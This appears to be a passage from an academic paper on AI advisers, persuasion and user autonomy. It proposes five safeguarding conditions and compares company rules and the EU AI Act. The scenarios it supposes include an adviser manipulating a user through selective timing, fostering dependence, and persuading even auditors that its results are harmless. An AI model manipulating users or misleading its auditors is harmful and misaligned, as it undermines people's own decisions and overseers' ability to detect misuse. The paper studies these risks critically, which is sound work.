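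*AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2026) argues that current chatbots lack the moral and rational capacities that genuine respect between persons requires. Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) reach a similar view about care, and describe reciprocity with a chatbot as structurally impossible. Each kept a journal while using Replika for about two weeks. One put "preposterous and dangerous ideas" to it to see how far it would go along with them, and met no resistance. A person learns nothing about herself from approval she would get whatever she said, even if the chatbot were conscious.

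How much the lack of genuine recognition matters depends on why autonomy needs recognition. Mackenzie argues that self-respect and self-trust seldom last long without other people's support. This claim is causal, and an AI's encouragement might have some of the same effects. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recommend separating what an AI observably does from claims about the capacities behind it. For the skills Meyers describes, what it does may be enough. A question that makes Rosa imagine an ordinary week at home with her father is just as useful if the AI asking it has no curiosity about the answer. But encouragement that comforts her only while she forgets it comes from an AI is a poor foundation for self-trust.

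Manzini and colleagues point out that an AI is also invulnerable to the ordinary sanctions between people, such as disappointment, anger and loss of trust. A friend who misled Rosa would risk the friendship. Lange (2026) adds that when trust in an AI breaks down, the party who acted is not the one the user talks to, so reconciliation isn't possible. If a company retrains Rosa's adviser and she feels betrayed, she can only complain to the adviser, which didn't make the decision. Lange therefore looks for external substitutes, such as assurances of continuity, for the constraints that operate inside human relationships.

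Having no stake can be an advantage, though. If Rosa stays in work, her sister may have to look after their father, and this could bias her sister's advice without either of them noticing. The adviser won't have to care for him. It can also explain the pension rules patiently, at any hour and as often as Rosa needs, and make a decent case for each option. But the company behind it does have a stake, since it may earn more if Rosa keeps coming back.

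An AI can therefore help cause someone's autonomy, and it may be an important cause for people whose families would punish them for asking a question. We have much less reason to think it can supply the recognition that some constitutive accounts require. Rosa would be best off with both the adviser and her sister.

### Conditions that could replace a duty to abstain

If influence can support autonomy, a rule for a superior persuader should pick out the kind that does. The main relational accounts suggest five conditions:

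1. The person can reply, and a good reply can change what the adviser recommends. This comes from Westlund's account of answerability and from Pisani's norms of conversation.
2. The adviser keeps up her skills of reflection and gives her an accurate idea of her own competence. Meyers's account requires the skills, and McLeod's requires that self-trust be justified.
3. She hears from several independent sources. Christman requires that people can reflect on their values in the light of reasonable alternatives, which they need to get from somewhere.
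4. She can leave the adviser at little cost. Oshana's account requires that she keep real control over the direction of her life.
5. Somebody outside the company can detect and stop misuse of the adviser. Pettit's theory requires this, because a promise of good behaviour leaves the company's power in place.

The first condition can be tested. Testers could run 100 pairs of conversations, with the two in each pair identical except for one of the user's replies. In one conversation the user gives a relevant reason for leaving work, for example that her father has stopped eating. In the other she gives an irrelevant one, for example that it is raining. An adviser that changed its recommendation in 40 of the conversations with a relevant reason and 3 of those with an irrelevant one would be responding to reasons. If it changed in 40 of each, it would be giving way to pressure, and if it never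 changed, the user's replies would be having no effect on its recommendation.

For the second condition, the adviser could ask for Rosa's view before giving its own and keep a record of how often she was right, so that she wouldn't judge herself only by the questions on which they disagreed. Manzini and colleagues recommend that developers test for emotional dependence and never create it on purpose, as they would by having an assistant claim to have missed the user. They suggest borrowing from the norms of therapists, who are friendly but take steps to keep some emotional distance.

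A small calculation shows why the sources in the third condition must be independent. Suppose Rosa asks three advisers a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will all agree on 52% of questions (0.8³ + 0.2³), and when they agree, they are right more than 98% of the time. On the other 48% they will disagree, so she can see that the question is hard and weigh the arguments on both sides. If the three are copies of one model, they will agree every time but be right only 80% of the time, and their agreement will make her more confident than she should be.

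Rosa will find it hard to leave if her adviser has ten years of memories about her that no rival can use. The company could make leaving easier by letting her take the records with her. Manzini and colleagues also doubt that accepting terms and conditions on the first day can cover everything an assistant later becomes to its user, so the company might ask for her consent again as its role grows. Users need to be able to leave easily, but they also need some protection from the company leaving them, so the condition shouldn't apply equally to both sides. When Luka, the company behind Replika, changed its companions' personalities in an update, many users were upset, and some described the experience as heartbreaking.

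On the fifth condition, *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026) argues that AI companies are morally responsible for harm from their chatbots because they keep some control after release and can monitor how people use them. This responsibility is not enough, because a company that can watch and alter millions of conversations is as well placed to hide misuse as to find it.

The conditions support one another. Rosa's freedom to leave is of little use if she has no other source of advice on when to do so. An outside inspector would struggle to tell whether the adviser had weakened her judgment if nobody had ever measured it.

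### Applying the conditions to Rosa

In variant A, where the adviser gives Rosa its reasons once, little about the conversation has to change. The adviser should invite her reply, mention the main reasons against its recommendation, and change that recommendation if she tells it something important. The larger changes are outside the conversation. Because the adviser could easily have misled her, Rosa needs somewhere else to check what it said, and outsiders need to be able to inspect the company behind it.

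Variant B, in which the adviser spends weeks choosing what to raise and when, would have to change a great deal. The adviser could no longer choose considerations because they were likely to make her agree, and it would have to accept it if she said she had decided to leave work. It could still time conversations for other purposes, such as waiting until she was rested to discuss something difficult, but it should be willing to tell her why. With these changes, variant B becomes a series of conversations like the one in variant A.

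In variant C, where Rosa consults the adviser before every serious decision, each conversation may already be faultless, but the features that build the habit need to change. The adviser could ask what she thinks first, show her how often she gets things right without it, and suggest that she talk to her sister about matters her sister knows better. It could also offer to stay out of some decisions. Rosa should be free to turn all of this down, because forcing independence on her would be paternalistic.

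Meeting these conditions still leaves trade-offs. An adviser that remembers Rosa's life gives better advice but is harder to leave. One that challenges her gives her practice in answering, but if it argues much better than she does, it will usually persuade her. She could partly address this by telling the adviser in advance which subjects she wants it to argue about.

### Company rules and the law

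Developers already publish rules about how their models may influence people. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude. It is central to Claude's training, although Anthropic warns that Claude may not always follow it. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic wants Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it was influencing someone, Anthropic regards that as a sign that something has gone wrong. This resembles the test of showing Rosa the whole plan before the persuasion starts, and it counts against variant B.

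Anthropic also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, but it accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who wants working code may not want to learn programming. The standard is sensible for code. For Rosa in variant C, though, it shares the weakness of every test of endorsement, because ten years with an adviser may have shaped what she would endorse.

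OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI's announcement of an earlier version, said that its models should help users make their own best decisions, avoid steering them with an agenda, and give critical feedback where appropriate. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, that version also ruled out steering by selective emphasis or omission, which is how the politician misled his two audiences. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models may not present an assistant as neutral while secretly promoting an agenda, and can lose access if they do.

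These rules mostly concern what an assistant says in a given answer. In October 2025 OpenAI added guidance on users' ties to the rest of the world, which discourages language that could isolate them or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. This guidance covers the user's relationship with the assistant, but it addresses emotional reliance more than Rosa's gradual loss of practice at deciding.

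Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. Microsoft intends the 37-page document to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Its main subject is human control of very capable AI, which BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) describes as a growing concern across the industry. Such control limits what the AI can do against the people in charge of it, but it helps Rosa only if those people are answerable to her. Microsoft addresses manipulation elsewhere, in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which lists a model's ability to "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale" among the capabilities the company tracks. This entry concerns what a model is able to do rather than any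 particular message.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has been binding since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort people's behaviour in harmful ways. Under the Act's preamble, the harm can accumulate over time, so a regulator needn't find it in a single message.

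This rule is broken only if there is harm. If staying in work is good for Rosa, the adviser in variant B has probably not broken it, even if its methods were manipulative and it settled the matter for her. The adviser in variant C is even further from breaking it, because it may use no technique at all.

| Rule | What it mainly governs | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution for Claude | Single conversations, with some guidance on long-term reliance | Anthropic |
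| OpenAI's Model Spec | Single answers, with some guidance on emotional reliance | OpenAI |
| Microsoft's draft code | People's control over AI systems | Microsoft, once it adopts the code |
| Article 5 of the EU AI Act | Manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, including harm over time | Public authorities and courts |

The companies' rules come closest to meeting the first two conditions, on replies and independent thinking. None of the four rules gives Rosa a second, independent adviser or the right to take her ten years of conversations to a competitor, though other laws may help her move them. Only the EU rule gives enforcement to someone other than the developer, and it covers the narrowest range of cases. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) compared seven governance frameworks and found that all of them treat every encounter between people and AI as a person using a tool.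 It proposes "relational impact assessments", which would at least make companies look at what happens to people over months of use.

### An adviser that always wins

Suppose Rosa's adviser meets all five conditions. It listens, it encourages her to think, she can leave, she consults other sources, and a regulator inspects the company. But whenever they disagree, she ends up agreeing with the adviser. A defender of abstention could say that the conditions have made their disagreements more civil without giving her any more say in the result.

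One reply is that Rosa still governs herself if she would have rejected bad advice. Auditors could test this by telling volunteers that some of the advice will be deliberately wrong, then instructing a copy of the adviser to argue for the worse answer on questions whose answers the auditors already know. If volunteers accepted the worse answer 2 times out of 10, their own judgment would still be protecting them, but if they accepted it 9 times out of 10, they would be depending on the adviser's honesty, and Rosa's thinking and replying would make little difference to what she decided.

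Such a test works for pensions and medicine, but not for what Rosa owes her father, because the auditors have no agreed answer to compare hers with. For questions like this, a defender of the conditions can bring back part of the duty to abstain. The adviser could set out the considerations on each side and leave the recommendation to people whose powers of argument are closer to Rosa's. Limits on length and speed might also help, since they removed the AI's measured advantage over coached debaters in the experiments on British policy. But Rosa may particularly want advice about her father, and a person with no family or friends to ask would lose the most.

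A right to refuse does little for Rosa if the adviser can always persuade her not to want to refuse. Replying that she can still decide for herself after losing the argument therefore does little to answer the objection that she always comes to agree.

None of these replies is enough if an adviser could make anybody believe anything. Such an adviser would still meet the conditions on paper, but it could convince even the auditors that their results were nothing to worry about. The conditions protect people only while the gap in persuasive ability is small enough that those people can notice a breach and act on it. Somebody would therefore have to measure the gap before a company released such a system, and the company would have to hold the system back if the gap were too large. That is also a duty of restraint, but it falls on the developer, while other people can still judge whether the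 developer has kept it.
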